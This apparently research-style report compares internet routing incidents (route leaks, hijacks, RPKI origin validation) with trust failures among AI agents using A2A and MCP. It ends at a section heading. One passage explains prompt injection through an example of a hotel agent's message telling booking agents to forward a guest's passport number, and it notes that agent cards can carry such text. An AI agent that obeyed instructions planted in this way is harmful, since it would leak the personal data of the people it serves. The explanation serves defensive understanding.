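# Trust Failures Among Interacting AI Agents and the Lessons of Internet Routing Incidents

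## What do internet routing and agent-to-agent protocols have in common?

Internet routing is how the separately run networks that make up the internet learn where to send traffic. Agent-to-agent protocols are shared formats that AI agents, often belonging to different companies, use to find one another and hand over work. The internet's present routing protocol dates from the late 1980s, and the main agent-to-agent protocol from 2025. In both systems, participants act on claims from parties they do not control, and many of those claims are second-hand. The public record of what happens when such claims are wrong is long for routing but only beginning for agents.

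### Networks, prefixes and announcements

An autonomous system (AS) is a network that one organisation runs under its own routing policy, and each has an identifying number. A broadband company, a university and a cloud provider may each run one. Testart and Clark (2020), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding the State of Internet Routing Security*, put the number of active ones at about 70,000. Many are direct competitors that must still decide whether to connect to each other, and on what terms. No single body is in charge of the whole. A new network needs no permission to join and no proof of competence, as APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) explains; it needs only one or more neighbours willing to connect. (APNIC is the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

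Each AS holds blocks of internet addresses called prefixes. In a prefix such as 198.18.0.0/16, the number after the slash is how many leading bits all the block's addresses share, so a larger number means a smaller block. A /16 contains 65,536 addresses and a /24 contains 256.

Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which prefixes they can reach. A network announces its prefix to its direct neighbours, and each neighbour may add its own number to the announcement and pass it on. The resulting list of numbers, called the AS path, starts with the latest network and ends with the origin.

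An example with five invented networks is enough to explain the rest. Some are customers, which pay a provider to carry their traffic to and from the whole internet. Others are peers, which exchange traffic with each other, usually without payment.

| Network | Who runs it | Connections | AS path it uses to reach the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 10 | A university, holder of 198.18.0.0/16 | Customer of AS 20 | (its own block) |
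| AS 20 | A large carrier | Provider to AS 10 and AS 40, peer of AS 30 | 10 |
| AS 30 | A second large carrier | Provider to AS 40 and AS 50, peer of AS 20 | 20 10 |
| AS 40 | A retailer | Customer of both AS 20 and AS 30 | 20 10 |
| AS 50 | A home broadband company | Customer of AS 30 | 30 20 10 |

The university announces its block to AS 20 with the path "10". AS 20 adds its number and sends "20 10" to AS 30 and to the retailer. AS 30 does the same and sends "30 20 10" to the retailer and to the broadband company. Traffic then follows the path back to the university.

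The retailer has now received two routes to the same block and has to choose one. According to APNIC's *A Survey on Securing Inter-Domain Routing Part 1*, a router first compares local preference, a value that each operator sets according to its own policy. If the routes tie, the one with the shorter AS path wins, and if they still tie, a series of tie-breakers follows. The retailer has no reason to favour either carrier, so it takes the shorter path, "20 10". A router also rejects any route whose path already contains its own number, which stops announcements from looping.

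### Why the smaller block wins

Routers compare routes this way only when the routes are to exactly the same prefix. Suppose the university also announces 198.18.7.0/24, a slice of its own block, because one campus has a separate link. Routers elsewhere keep both entries. When a packet's destination address matches both, the router follows the entry with the longer prefix, meaning the smaller block. This rule is called longest-prefix match. Local preference and path length don't affect the choice, so the router picks a /24 with a long path through an expensive provider over a /16 one hop away.

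The rule has legitimate uses, such as the campus link, so routers cannot simply refuse more-specific routes. But whoever announces the smaller block also gets its traffic from every router that receives the announcement.

### The export rule

Networks decide which routes to pass on mostly for financial reasons. A network earns money from traffic to and from its customers, so it announces their routes to its providers, its peers and its other customers. Carrying traffic between two providers, or between a provider and a peer, uses capacity and earns nothing, so a network usually announces routes learned from a provider or a peer only to its customers.

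Every step in the table follows the rule. AS 20 learned the university's route from a customer, so it could send the route to its peer. AS 30 learned the route from a peer and sent it only to its own customers. The retailer learned the route from two providers and has no customers, so it should not send the route to anyone.

The same economics shape route choice. Operators commonly set local preference to prefer customer routes over peer routes, and peer routes over provider routes. All of this rests on custom and contract. BGP has no built-in way to represent that one neighbour pays another, and it carries announcements that break the rule just as it carries those that follow it.

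### Leaks, false origins and forged paths

Suppose a technician at the retailer makes a configuration error, and AS 40 passes the route it learned from AS 20 on to AS 30, with the path "40 20 10". AS 30 already has a shorter route from its peer, but it switches to the new one because that route comes from a customer and local preference ranks above path length. Traffic from the broadband company to the university now crosses the retailer's links, which were not built to carry it. Passing a route to a neighbour that should not receive it, usually by mistake, is called a route leak. If AS 30 has other peers, the leak may reach them too, since the export rule allows AS 30 to send a customer's route to everyone.

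The leaked announcement is accurate, and the retailer can reach the university through AS 20. But AS 40 should not have offered that path.

A hijack occurs when a network announces addresses, or a path to them, that it has no right to announce. It takes two main forms. In the first, a false origin, the retailer announces 198.18.0.0/16 as its own, with the path "40". AS 30 prefers this route to the genuine one because it comes from a customer. AS 20 has two customer routes of equal length and uses a tie-breaker to choose between them, so the hijacker may attract traffic from only part of the internet. In the second, the retailer announces the smaller block 198.18.7.0/24. No other route covers exactly that block, so both carriers send the retailer the traffic for those 256 addresses.

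With a forged path, the retailer announces the university's block with the path "40 10", as if the two had a direct link. The origin is correct, so a check on the origin alone, which is the main use of the certificate system RPKI, would let this route through.

The network that attracts the traffic can discard it, as Testart and Clark point out, or answer it from a server that imitates the real one. It can also use the captured addresses to send spam. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the network acted deliberately, because a mistyped prefix and a theft can produce the same announcement. According to Testart and Clark, the hard part of detection is distinguishing between legitimate changes, mistakes and attacks.

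APNIC compares BGP to a "hearsay network". Its designers worked in the small and mutually trusting internet of the 1980s, and the protocol requires no credentials and passes on no proof of authority. It still worked this way as the global routing table grew from about 20,000 entries in 1993 to almost a million in 2021. Routers have some assurance about their immediate neighbours, because most open a session only with an address and AS number that an operator has entered by hand. AS 30 can therefore be fairly sure that it is connected to the retailer, but BGP gives it no way to check whether the retailer's statement about the university is true.

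Routers could check announcements against a database of correct answers, but owners change how they use their addresses and forget to update the record, so a router that relied on it would drop valid routes. Testart and Clark explain the appeal of using the network's own announcements as the record of what is where. This avoids the upkeep but lets any participant lie about itself.

### Agents, tools and agent cards

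An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools and messages with some independence. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the next action, from ordinary automated workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps. The paper also distinguishes closed groups of agents, which work under one controlling system, from open groups, in which agents from different developers work together. The open groups are the ones that resemble the internet.

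Two protocols matter most here. The first, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server offers a tool, such as a calendar or a database search, in a standard format, so developers do not have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and tool. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a count of more than 70,000 potential servers by February 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, servers declare what they support, and the program that hosts the agent is responsible for enforcing security boundaries.

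Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is a protocol that connects agents to each other. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports support from more than 150 organisations and production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. The number of supporters is only a rough measure of use, but Microsoft and Amazon have also built the protocol into their cloud platforms.

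A2A standardises four things, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, sets out:

- an agent card, which describes an agent;
- a task, which is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed";
- a message, which may contain text, files or structured data;
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

The design assumes that the client, the agent that asks for the work, sees none of the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

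The card is a machine-readable file giving the agent's name, its provider, the address to contact, the credentials it requires and a list of skills, each described in plain words. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes three ways to find a card: at a fixed location on the provider's web domain, in a catalogue, or by direct configuration. A person may choose the partner agent beforehand, but *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, also describes an agent searching for a partner during a task, when the need arises.

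The client can check some of this. The specification recommends that it verify the server's web certificate, which ties the connection to a domain name. Providers can also choose to sign their cards. The Linux Foundation presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. In the second part of the same guide to A2A, however, Ghumare says only that a signature protects the card against alteration, and that the client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Ghumare's reading fits the specification better, because a client may fetch the verifying key from an address supplied in the signature, and an impostor can sign its own card with its own key.

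A signature does not show whether an agent is good at what its card advertises. The skills on the card have no formal meaning that software could test, so the client matches tasks to agents using a list its developer maintains or, often, a language model that reads the descriptions and chooses.

### One request through three agents

The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* describes an assistant that plans a trip with help from specialised agents. A smaller version with three owners shows how a request travels. A traveller asks the assistant on her phone to book a refundable three-night stay in Lisbon for no more than 450 euros.

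1. The assistant, which belongs to the phone's maker, fetches a travel agency's card. Its model reads the skills and settles on the agency's agent.
2. The assistant sends a message in ordinary language, along with the credentials that the card asks for. The agency's agent opens a task and returns its identifier.
3. The agency has no rooms of its own. Its agent fetches a hotel chain's card and sends the chain's agent a new message, in its own words.
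4. The hotel's agent uses MCP to search the chain's reservation system and finds a room for 430 euros.
5. Before it charges anyone, the hotel's agent needs approval, so it marks its task as awaiting authorisation. The agency's agent cannot approve the charge either and marks its own task the same way. The assistant puts the question to the traveller.
6. She agrees. The hotel's agent makes the booking and returns a confirmation, the agency's agent returns one based on it, and the assistant reports that the trip is booked.

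The traveller, the assistant, the agency's agent and the hotel's agent form a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which authority for a task has passed. The specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent on the way can read a password or token passed along the chain.

The content of the request has less protection. If the agency's agent leaves out the word "refundable", the hotel's agent can follow its instructions correctly and the traveller still gets the wrong room. The hotel's agent never saw the traveller's own words, and her assistant never saw the agency's message to the hotel. The assistant sees only a card, a task identifier, a state and a result. A BGP route at least lists the networks it supposedly passed through, whereas A2A's principle of opaque execution means the agency's agent does not have to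 reveal that a hotel's agent was involved.

### The shared structure and the main difference

The retailer and the travel agency each stand between two parties that have no dealings with each other, and each relays a claim that the receiver cannot easily check at its source. AS 30 has a contract with the retailer but not with the university, and the assistant deals with the agency's agent but not with the hotel's. Every party is independent and sets its own policy, and no central authority examines the claims as they pass. BGP has never had such an authority, and A2A has no standard registry of agents, so each organisation builds or buys its own catalogue.

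Both kinds of protocol also have network effects, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The more parties use a protocol, the more others gain by joining. A network uses BGP because every other network does, and it cannot change the protocol alone for the same reason.

The parallel with routing is closer for tasks than for agent cards. A client can fetch an agent card directly from its owner's domain over an encrypted connection, whereas most networks receive routes to a distant prefix only through other networks. Agents also choose which partners to send requests to, while a BGP announcement can spread across the internet unrequested.

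The main difference is that routers exchange short formal claims, while agents exchange open-ended language. A route consists of a prefix, a path and a few other attributes in fixed fields. Barring a software fault, a router that receives one can only use it, pass it on or drop it. The hotel's agent, however, may write that the room has a sea view and add that booking agents should forward the guest's passport number to a certain address. The first statement is a claim and the second is an instruction, but both reach the agency's agent as text in the same input, and its model has to tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text in an agent's input and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. Cards can carry such text too, since their descriptions also go into the receiving agent's model.

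Language is also harder to verify than routing data. A registry can sign a record of who holds 198.18.0.0/16 because that question has one right answer, but no registry can certify that a hotel is quiet or that an agent has understood what a traveller meant by a reasonable price. Agents also often rewrite the requests they pass on, whereas a well-behaved router adds its number to a route and leaves the prefix unchanged. If a travel agency's agent rewords a traveller's request, a signature over the original words will no longer match.

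## How does one network's mistake disrupt many others?

A route leak can spread across much of the internet when only one network has broken the export rule. The other networks may be following their normal policies, which favour the leaked route and allow them to pass it on.

### A leak, step by step

In the earlier example, the retailer, AS 40, receives a route to the university from one of its carriers, AS 20, and leaks it to the other, AS 30. Suppose a foreign carrier, AS 60, is a peer of AS 30 and pays a provider, AS 70, to reach the university by the path "70 20 10".

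1. A technician at the retailer removes the filter on its connection to AS 30. The route "40 20 10" leaks, and AS 30 switches to it, as before, because it comes from a customer.
2. AS 30 did not announce the university to AS 60 while its route came from a peer. Now it does, with the path "30 40 20 10".
3. AS 60 pays for traffic through AS 70 but not for traffic through a peer. It takes the longer path and announces it to its own customers.
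4. Traffic from AS 60, AS 30 and their customers enters the retailer's network on one link and leaves on another. If each link carries 10 gigabits per second and 40 arrive, about three-quarters of the traffic has nowhere to go. The retailer's own online shop slows down or disappears along with it.
5. AS 30 offers the route to AS 20 as well, but AS 20 finds its own number in the path and rejects it. Customers of AS 20 still reach the university normally, so an engineer who tests from there sees nothing wrong.

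If AS 60 had also been a peer of AS 20, it would have ignored the leak, because the direct path would have been the shorter of two peer routes. Networks choose a leaked route of this kind only where it is cheaper or shorter, but they use a leaked more-specific route regardless of price or path length.

In June 2019 Allegheny Technologies, an American metals company, mistakenly passed thousands of routes from one provider, DQE Communications, to another, Verizon. According to *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents* (Madory, 2023), many were more-specific routes, for small blocks of addresses, generated by DQE's route optimiser. This software splits blocks up to steer a network's own traffic. The more-specific routes spread throughout the internet and drew a large volume of traffic to Allegheny.

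### Three earlier incidents

The first major disruption of this kind began on 25 April 1997 at MAI Network Services, an American provider that used the number AS 7007. A customer sent about 23,000 routes to one of MAI's routers, and MAI had no filter to stop them, as Bono (1997) admitted the next day in *7007 Explanation and Apology*. The router then split the address blocks into smaller ones and erased the routes' AS paths. More than 73,000 routes appeared to originate at AS 7007, and the carrier Sprint accepted them and passed them on.

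The operator Avi Freedman described the incident from outside MAI in *7007* (1997), a message to the NANOG mailing list for North American network operators. The small blocks displaced even routes that one customer used inside its own network. Freedman's team kept resetting connections to remove the blocks, but they came back because Sprint, UUNET and MCI all had copies. MAI cut its link to Sprint after 15 minutes and had unplugged all its equipment by 12:15. Ten minutes later, Sprint was still seeing routes from an unplugged router. Bono took calls from around the world until late afternoon.

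Nobody has established why the router rewrote the routes. MAI suspected a software bug. A later message to the NANOG list attributed the change to a setup that passed the routes through RIP, an older protocol that does not record block sizes. But Bono had said that MAI was not running RIP.

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom deliberately announced a false route for YouTube, which then unintentionally spread abroad. The government had ordered YouTube blocked inside the country, so the company announced part of YouTube's address space and discarded the traffic. YouTube was announcing a /22, a block of 1,024 addresses. According to *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by the European address registry RIPE NCC, Pakistan Telecom announced a /24 inside that block, and its provider PCCW forwarded the announcement to the rest of the internet. CircleID, an internet infrastructure site, pointed out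 that PCCW had not checked whether its customer was entitled to the addresses.

Refice's *YouTube Prefix Hijacking* shows that the false route appeared at 18:47 UTC. YouTube responded at 20:07 by announcing the same /24. Because the two routes covered the same block, networks closer to Pakistan Telecom kept sending traffic there. YouTube then announced smaller blocks, /25s, which networks preferred if they accepted them. The hijack ended at about 21:00, when PCCW withdrew the route and disconnected Pakistan Telecom.

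A route leak by Telekom Malaysia on 12 June 2015 showed how congestion can harm networks whose routes have not changed. The company announced a large part of the global routing table, and Level 3, one of the world's largest carriers, accepted the routes and passed them to its peers. Kephart's *Route Leak Causes Global Outage in Level 3 Network* describes how the diverted traffic flooded Level 3's network for two hours. Google's traffic was diverted without serious effect because Google had direct links to many other networks. The bank Capital One fared worse, even though its routes stayed the same, because Level 3 was one of its main providers. For hours, fewer than half of the attempts to load the bank's home page succeeded.

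### The Cloudflare leak of 22 January 2026

Cloudflare runs data centres around the world that deliver and protect other companies' websites. It had been sending some traffic for its Bogotá data centre through Miami. After an upgrade made this unnecessary, its engineers wanted to stop a router in Miami from announcing Bogotá's addresses. Their change deleted one line from each of nine export policies, the rules that determine which routes the router may announce to its neighbours (Herdes and Strickx, 2026, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*).

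Each deleted line referred to a list of Bogotá's prefixes. In the rule that Herdes and Strickx print, the list had stood beside a second condition:

| | Routes the rule allowed the router to announce |
|---|---|
| Before the change | Routes that are on the Bogotá list and are "internal" |
| After the change | Routes that are "internal" |

A route had to meet every condition in the rule, so each condition narrowed the set of routes the rule allowed. Without the list, the rule still permitted announcements but no longer limited them to Bogotá. To announce fewer routes, the engineers needed to delete the whole rule.

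On this make of router, "internal" covers any route learned from another router in the same network, even if the route first came from outside. Cloudflare's routers share routes from its peers with one another, so a route to Facebook's owner, Meta, counted as internal in Miami.

Cloudflare merged the change into its automation code at 19:52 UTC, and at 20:25 the automation applied it to the Miami router. The router began offering peers and providers all the IPv6 routes that Cloudflare shares across its own network. (IPv6 is the newer of the internet's two address formats. The older one was unaffected.)

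One leaked route to Meta had the path "64112 22850 174 3356 13335 32934". Read from the right, it starts at Meta and passes through Cloudflare, AS 13335, to the carrier Lumen, AS 3356. Meta is Cloudflare's peer and Lumen is its provider, so Cloudflare should not have passed the route from one to the other. Three more networks then relayed it. The route had travelled this far by 20:26:49, less than two minutes after the automation ran, according to timestamps published by Herdes and Strickx.

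Cloudflare's network team began investigating at 20:40. At 20:50 an operator reversed the change by hand and paused the automation so it could not apply the change again. The leak had lasted 25 minutes.

In the meantime, diverted traffic congested Cloudflare's link between Miami and Atlanta, causing delays and lost data for some of its own customers. Meta and other networks whose addresses Cloudflare had announced also suffered, because firewall filters on Cloudflare's routers accept only traffic for Cloudflare's own services and customers. Those filters are a sensible protection in normal times, but here they discarded the other networks' traffic, about 12 gigabits per second at the peak, instead of letting it take a detour to its destination.

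Cloudflare is fixing the fault in its automation and adding a test that checks for empty or faulty policy terms before a change goes live. It also plans to detect bad changes sooner. Its export policies will use BGP communities, which are labels that routers attach to routes, and will explicitly reject any route labeled as coming from a peer or provider. An overly broad rule should then no longer be enough to cause a leak. Cloudflare is also preparing to use route checks that do not depend on hand-written policy.

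The company was expert and had written about other networks' leaks many times. Herdes and Strickx call the failure very similar to an outage that Cloudflare caused in 2020.

### Error or intent? The Venezuelan leaks

Cloudflare knows what went wrong because it can read its own configuration. Outsiders see only the announcements.

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A general had mentioned cyber operations in support of the raid, so the security researcher Graham Helton searched public routing records and found a route leak from the day before. In *Radar #16*, Helton (2026) reported that eight prefixes had taken an unusual path through CANTV, Venezuela's state telecoms company. The prefixes belonged to Dayco Telecom, a hosting company in Caracas, and served banks, internet providers and email servers. Helton noted that whoever controls a point on such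 a path could in theory collect a great deal of intelligence.

Herdes, in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, confirmed the leak but suggested a more ordinary cause. CANTV had made the same mistake as the retailer, taking routes from one of its providers, the Italian carrier Sparkle, and passing them to another, the Colombian carrier V.tal GlobeNet. CANTV had caused eleven leaks since the beginning of December. It was also already Dayco's provider, so it had little reason to divert traffic it could carry anyway.

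Herdes suggests that CANTV's export filter may have checked only whether a prefix belonged to a customer, and not which neighbour had supplied the route. Such a filter would do no harm while Dayco's direct route was available. If that route failed, CANTV's router would switch to a provider's route to the same prefix, and the filter would let it out because the prefix belonged to a customer.

CANTV's number appears nine times in a row in the leaked paths. Operators repeat their number like this to make a path longer and so less attractive. Herdes sees this as evidence against interception, since a spy would want to attract traffic. Helton wondered whether the repetition was meant to keep traffic away from CANTV.

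The eleven leaks are better evidence. A network that leaks about every three days is likely to have a leak near any important date, so the timing is weak evidence of intent. But Madory has warned that an attacker may disguise a deliberate diversion as an accident, so the pattern does not exclude intent. Error is much more likely, though Herdes concedes that nobody can know for certain what happened that day.

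### Do very short leaks matter?

Doug Madory, who analyses routing for the network monitoring company Kentik, argues in APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) that many, perhaps most, of the leaks on public trackers are brief by-products of routes disappearing.

When a network withdraws a prefix, the withdrawal takes time to spread. A router that loses its best route switches to the next best one it has stored and announces that. Moments later that route turns out to be dead too, and the router tries another. Engineers call this path hunting. A single withdrawal can trigger roughly ten times as many announcements as withdrawals. Some of the fallback routes break the export rule. Routers normally don't use them because better ones exist, but they may appear briefly during path hunting.

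Madory timed several leaks. One reported on 31 March 2026 appeared twice from one vantage point, for less than a second each time. Another, on 1 April, lasted just over two seconds, and one on 7 April lasted almost a minute. Cloudflare's tracker reports a leak whenever a single announcement contains a forbidden path, so it counts these brief leaks alongside ones that last for hours. To identify the harmful ones, a tracker would have to record how long each leak lasted and how far it spread.

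Ivan Pepelnjak, a network engineer who writes the ipSpace blog, disagreed in *Worth Reading* (2026). He accepts that the brief leaks do not change the outcome, since the route is gone anyway, but compares ignoring them to ignoring "a dead canary in the coal mine". A network that relays a bad route when it has nothing better is not enforcing a routing policy, and Pepelnjak expects it to be just as likely to relay a bad route that an intruder injects.

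The two positions are closer than they look. The APNIC article recounts how Alexander Azimov, an engineer who helped design defences against leaks, made the same point to Madory in 2018. Azimov advised using brief leaks to warn the networks concerned about their missing safeguards, but leaving those leaks out of the statistics. This seems right, because a two-second leak is good evidence of a missing filter but weak evidence of disruption.

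The Venezuelan case supports Pepelnjak in particular. Madory found that the reported leak appeared while one of Dayco's prefixes was recovering from a brief outage, and that a different path replaced it about 30 seconds later. But the replacement and the path used before the outage also ran from one of CANTV's providers to another, so the brief leak had drawn attention to a longer-lasting one.

### How many incidents are there?

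The number of route leaks and hijacks depends on how they are counted. The network security company Qrator, now also known as Curator, publishes two kinds of count. One is the number of different networks that leaked or hijacked at least one route in an average month. The other covers only "global" incidents, which pass thresholds for the number of prefixes and networks affected and for how widely the bad routes spread. Qrator does not give the threshold values. The table combines figures from three Qrator reports, *2025 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026), *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026), and *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026). It also draws on two Russian news accounts of Qrator's third-quarter figures, CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) and Antipov's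 *Интернет лихорадит* (2026).

| Period | Global leaks | Global hijacks | Networks that leaked, per month | Networks that hijacked, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33 | 5 | 1,977 | 10,412 |
| 2025 | 25 | 5 | 1,966 | 8,587 |
| January–March 2026 | 7 | 1 | about the same as in 2025 | 7,619 |
| April–June 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1,996 | 6,047 |
| July–September 2026 | 11 | 1 | 6.4% fewer than a year earlier | 38.2% fewer than a year earlier |

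There were 25 global leaks in the first nine months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. CNews reports that the company considers the third-quarter number abnormally high. These totals are too small for one bad quarter to establish a trend.

The hijack column may include innocent mistakes as well as attacks. Qrator attributes its steep fall to the spread of RPKI, a certificate system. Defences against leaks are at a much earlier stage, and the number of leaking networks has hardly changed.

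### What lets a mistake spread

Four conditions recur in these incidents. First, other networks prefer the bad route. AS 7007 and Pakistan Telecom announced smaller address blocks, which all networks prefer to larger ones. Lumen could have chosen Cloudflare's leaked routes to Meta without that advantage if, like most carriers, it prefers routes from its customers. CANTV's padded paths suggest that a bad route does little damage when no other network prefers it.

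The next condition is that a neighbour accepts the route without filtering it. MAI, PCCW and Level 3 could each have contained the problem with one check. Such checks limited a leak on 1 May 2025, when the American broadband company Cox announced about 4,650 extra routes. That is more than in most leaks, yet many parts of the internet were unaffected. APNIC found that all but seven of the routes contradicted Cox's own signed records in RPKI, so networks that checked the records had dropped them.

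Routers also relay routes automatically, offering each route they accept to the next networks within seconds and without human review. Cloudflare's leak had crossed four other networks before anyone at the company was investigating it. In 1997 the relaying continued even after the source had lost power, because each network could learn which routes were still valid only from its neighbours.

Finally, people detect and correct the mistake slowly, partly because those it harms often cannot stop it. Even though Cloudflare controlled the faulty router, it took 15 minutes to begin investigating and ten more to undo the change. YouTube, which had no such control, took 80 minutes to make its first counter-announcement, and the hijack ended only when PCCW, Pakistan Telecom's provider, withdrew the route.

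## What does RPKI verify, and which false routes does it accept?

In 2008 PCCW could have stopped the YouTube hijack by checking whether YouTube had authorised Pakistan Telecom to announce its addresses. But the databases available for this check, the Internet Routing Registries, were unreliable. Networks file their own routing plans in them, but their design doesn't restrict who can file a record for a given address block, according to the second part of APNIC's *A survey on securing inter-domain routing* (2021). The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a certificate system in which a statement about an address block is valid only if it can be verified with the holder's certificate.

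### From the registries to the router

Five regional registries hand out internet addresses: AFRINIC, APNIC, ARIN, LACNIC and RIPE NCC. Each is also a trust anchor, which means software that checks RPKI records starts from the registries' public keys and accepts only records it can trace back to one of them. The registry signs a certificate listing the address blocks an organisation holds.

The holder can then sign Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs). Under the current standard, which Snijders (2024) sets out in *A Profile for Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs)*, a ROA contains:

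- one AS number, for the network that may originate the routes;
- one or more prefixes;
- for each prefix, an optional maximum length, which sets the smallest block that the network may announce inside it.

Without a maximum length, the ROA authorises only the exact prefix. A holder who wants two networks to announce the same block signs two ROAs. Each ROA comes with a certificate, and software must reject the whole ROA if any of its prefixes lies outside the blocks on that certificate. The university in the earlier example therefore cannot sign a working ROA for anyone else's addresses.

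Most holders let their registry manage the signing for them, though some run their own certification authority. APNIC (2026) counted 344,209 ROAs at the end of 2025. They reach routers in four steps:

1. The holder or its registry publishes the ROA in a repository, an online store that anyone can read.
2. Each network that wants to check routes runs a validator. This program downloads the contents of all the repositories, perhaps every ten minutes, and checks the signatures.
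3. The validator reduces the ROAs that pass to a plain list. Each entry has a prefix, a maximum length and an AS number.
4. The validator sends the list to the network's routers, which compare incoming routes with it.

Routers do no cryptography themselves. Bush (2014) explains in *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* that this spares them extra work but makes them rely on whatever the validator sends.

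### The rule

Route origin validation (ROV) uses only two facts about a route: its prefix and its origin, the last number in the AS path. Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, define two relations between a route and an entry on the validator's list. An entry covers a route if the route's prefix is the same block as the entry's, or a smaller block inside it. An entry matches a route if it covers the route, the route's prefix is no longer than the maximum length, and the origin is the AS number in the entry. Every route then gets one of three verdicts:

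- **Valid:** at least one entry matches the route.
- **Invalid:** at least one entry covers the route, but none matches it.
- **Not found:** no entry covers the route.

A ROA for a large block therefore affects every smaller block inside it. Suppose the university has lent a /24 to a hospital, which announces it from its own network. If the university signs a ROA for its /16 and the hospital has none, the hospital's route changes from not found to invalid. Bush tells holders to make sure such customers have correct ROAs first. A holder can also use the rule to keep a block out of service by signing a ROA for AS 0. No legitimate route can have that origin, so any announcement of the block is invalid unless another ROA matches it.

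RPKI validation only labels a route, and each operator decides what to do with the label. Bush recommends dropping invalid routes instead of giving them a low preference, because routers forward traffic along the route with the longest matching prefix, whatever its preference.

### Six routes and their verdicts

The university, AS 10, holds 198.18.0.0/16 and announces it as a single block. It might sign a ROA with a maximum length of 24, so that it can split the block later, or a stricter ROA that authorizes only the /16. The table shows how AS 30, the second large carrier, would classify six routes under each ROA.

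| Route | AS path | Verdict if the ROA permits blocks down to /24 | Verdict if the ROA permits only the /16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198.18.0.0/16, the true route | 20 10 | Valid | Valid |
| 198.18.7.0/24, announced by the retailer as its own | 40 | Invalid | Invalid |
| 198.18.7.0/24, with the university as a forged origin | 40 10 | Valid | Invalid |
| 198.18.0.0/16, with the university as a forged origin | 40 10 | Valid | Valid |
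| 198.18.0.0/16, leaked by the retailer | 40 20 10 | Valid | Valid |
| 198.51.100.0/24, held by a museum with no ROA | Any | Not found | Not found |

When the retailer announces the /24 as its own, the route is invalid because the ROA covers it but the origin is 40 instead of 10. The retailer can avoid this by adding a 10 to the end of the path, since BGP does not require the university to sign anything. With the looser ROA, the forged route then matches, and it draws traffic from both carriers because no other route is as specific. With the stricter ROA, the forged route is invalid because its prefix is too long.

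A forged route for the whole /16 passes validation under either ROA, but it captures less traffic because it competes with the true route. AS 20 keeps its shorter direct path, while AS 30 again switches to its customer's route.

The leaked route is valid because its origin is genuine and the rule does not cover the rest of the path. Anyone can announce the museum's addresses and get the same result as the museum itself.

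### The advice on maximum length

A ROA for a /16 with a maximum length of 24 authorises 511 different prefixes: the /16 itself, two /17s, four /18s and so on down to 256 /24s. The university announces only one of them, so an attacker can forge a route to any of the other 510 without competing with a genuine route to the same prefix.

The internet standards body's guidance therefore recommends "minimal" ROAs, which list only the prefixes that a network actually announces. The guidance, *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (RFC 9319; Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022), advises holders to avoid the maximum length field in general. If the university did announce 198.18.7.0/24 for a campus link, it would list that block as well as the /16. An attacker could still forge a route to the campus block, but the forged route would have to compete with the real one.

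In June 2017, 12% of the prefixes in ROAs had a maximum length longer than the prefix itself, and 84% of those were vulnerable to this kind of forgery.

Some address holders have good reason to authorise a route they do not normally announce. A company under a flood of attack traffic may pay a protection service to announce part of its address space, filter the traffic and return the legitimate part. Because a new ROA spreads more slowly than a new route, the company has to sign one for the service in advance. Until the service announces the block, an attacker can forge a route that appears to originate from the service, and RPKI will accept it as valid.

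Minimal ROAs also limit how a victim can respond to a hijack. YouTube responded in 2008 by announcing smaller and smaller blocks, but if it had signed a minimal ROA, networks that filter invalid routes would have dropped those announcements too. Gilad and colleagues still recommend minimal ROAs because they make the attack less likely to succeed.

### How far do invalid routes spread?

Public collectors record the routing tables of hundreds of networks, called vantage points, so researchers can measure a route's reach by counting the vantage points that have it. In 2022 Kentik found that most globally routed IPv4 prefixes reached about 295 vantage points. Madory and Snijders (2024) report in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that invalid routes reached an average of 82.5 at the start of 2022 and 62.5 in April 2024. These averages exclude routes that reached fewer than ten vantage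 points, so they overstate the average reach of all invalid routes.

Invalid routes might also spread less because they come from poorly connected networks. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, largely avoid this problem by following the same routes over time. They identified 73 IPv6 prefixes that lost their authorisation while the networks announcing them, and those networks' direct providers, stayed the same. The routes were visible in a median of 256 networks before losing authorisation and 17 afterwards.

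Filtering by large carriers accounts for much of the effect, since a route they drop has few other ways to spread. Angola Cables, an international carrier, appears to have tightened its filtering on 29 April 2026. Tian and colleagues were tracking 438 prefixes with invalid routes, about 200 of which had been visible through the carrier. That number fell to about 60 by that afternoon and to between 4 and 20 after 6 May.

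Tian and colleagues also sent probes to see where traffic went. When the only route to a prefix was invalid, about a quarter of the probes headed for the invalid origin, and most of the others stopped early. When the researchers repeated some of these failed probes after the routes had become valid, 91% headed for the origin, so filtering had probably blocked them before. When there was also a legitimate route, fewer than 10% of probes went only towards the invalid origin.

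### How a network that filters can still be misdirected

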